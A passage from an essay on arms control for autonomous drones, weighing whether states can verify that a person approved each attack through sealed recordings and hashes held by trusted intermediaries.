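Whether the remaining methods are good enough depends on what verification is for. Mittelsteadt cites a standard from Paul Nitze, a former American deputy defence secretary, who said that a state should be able to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the violator the benefit. Checking records after a year would fail that standard in a short war, because the violator might already have won. Gubrud replies that the risk of later exposure should be enough to deter states. That risk might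 deter a state that cares about its reputation and expects to fight again, but it would do less to reassure a general who fears that an enemy will switch its whole drone fleet to autonomous attack on the first morning of a war.

The sceptics are right that nobody can confirm in advance that a drone will never attack without human approval. But official assurances often claim only that a person approved a particular past attack. The sceptics' argument is much weaker against that claim, because an investigator can test it against a sealed record.

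No international body exists to hold the hashes, because states have not yet agreed on a treaty. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026). Altmann suggests that states could start without one by depositing their hashes with a trusted intermediary, which would confirm on request that a recording was authentic. Fujimoto and Benz, who doubt that the world is ready for AI arms control, also favour voluntary steps towards openness.

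A government could do this on its own, perhaps with a court or a national auditor as the intermediary. Offering to do so would be fairly strong evidence that a state keeps its promise, because a state whose weapons often attacked without approval would risk exposure. A refusal would be weaker evidence of a broken promise, because a state with nothing to hide might still want to protect its cameras.
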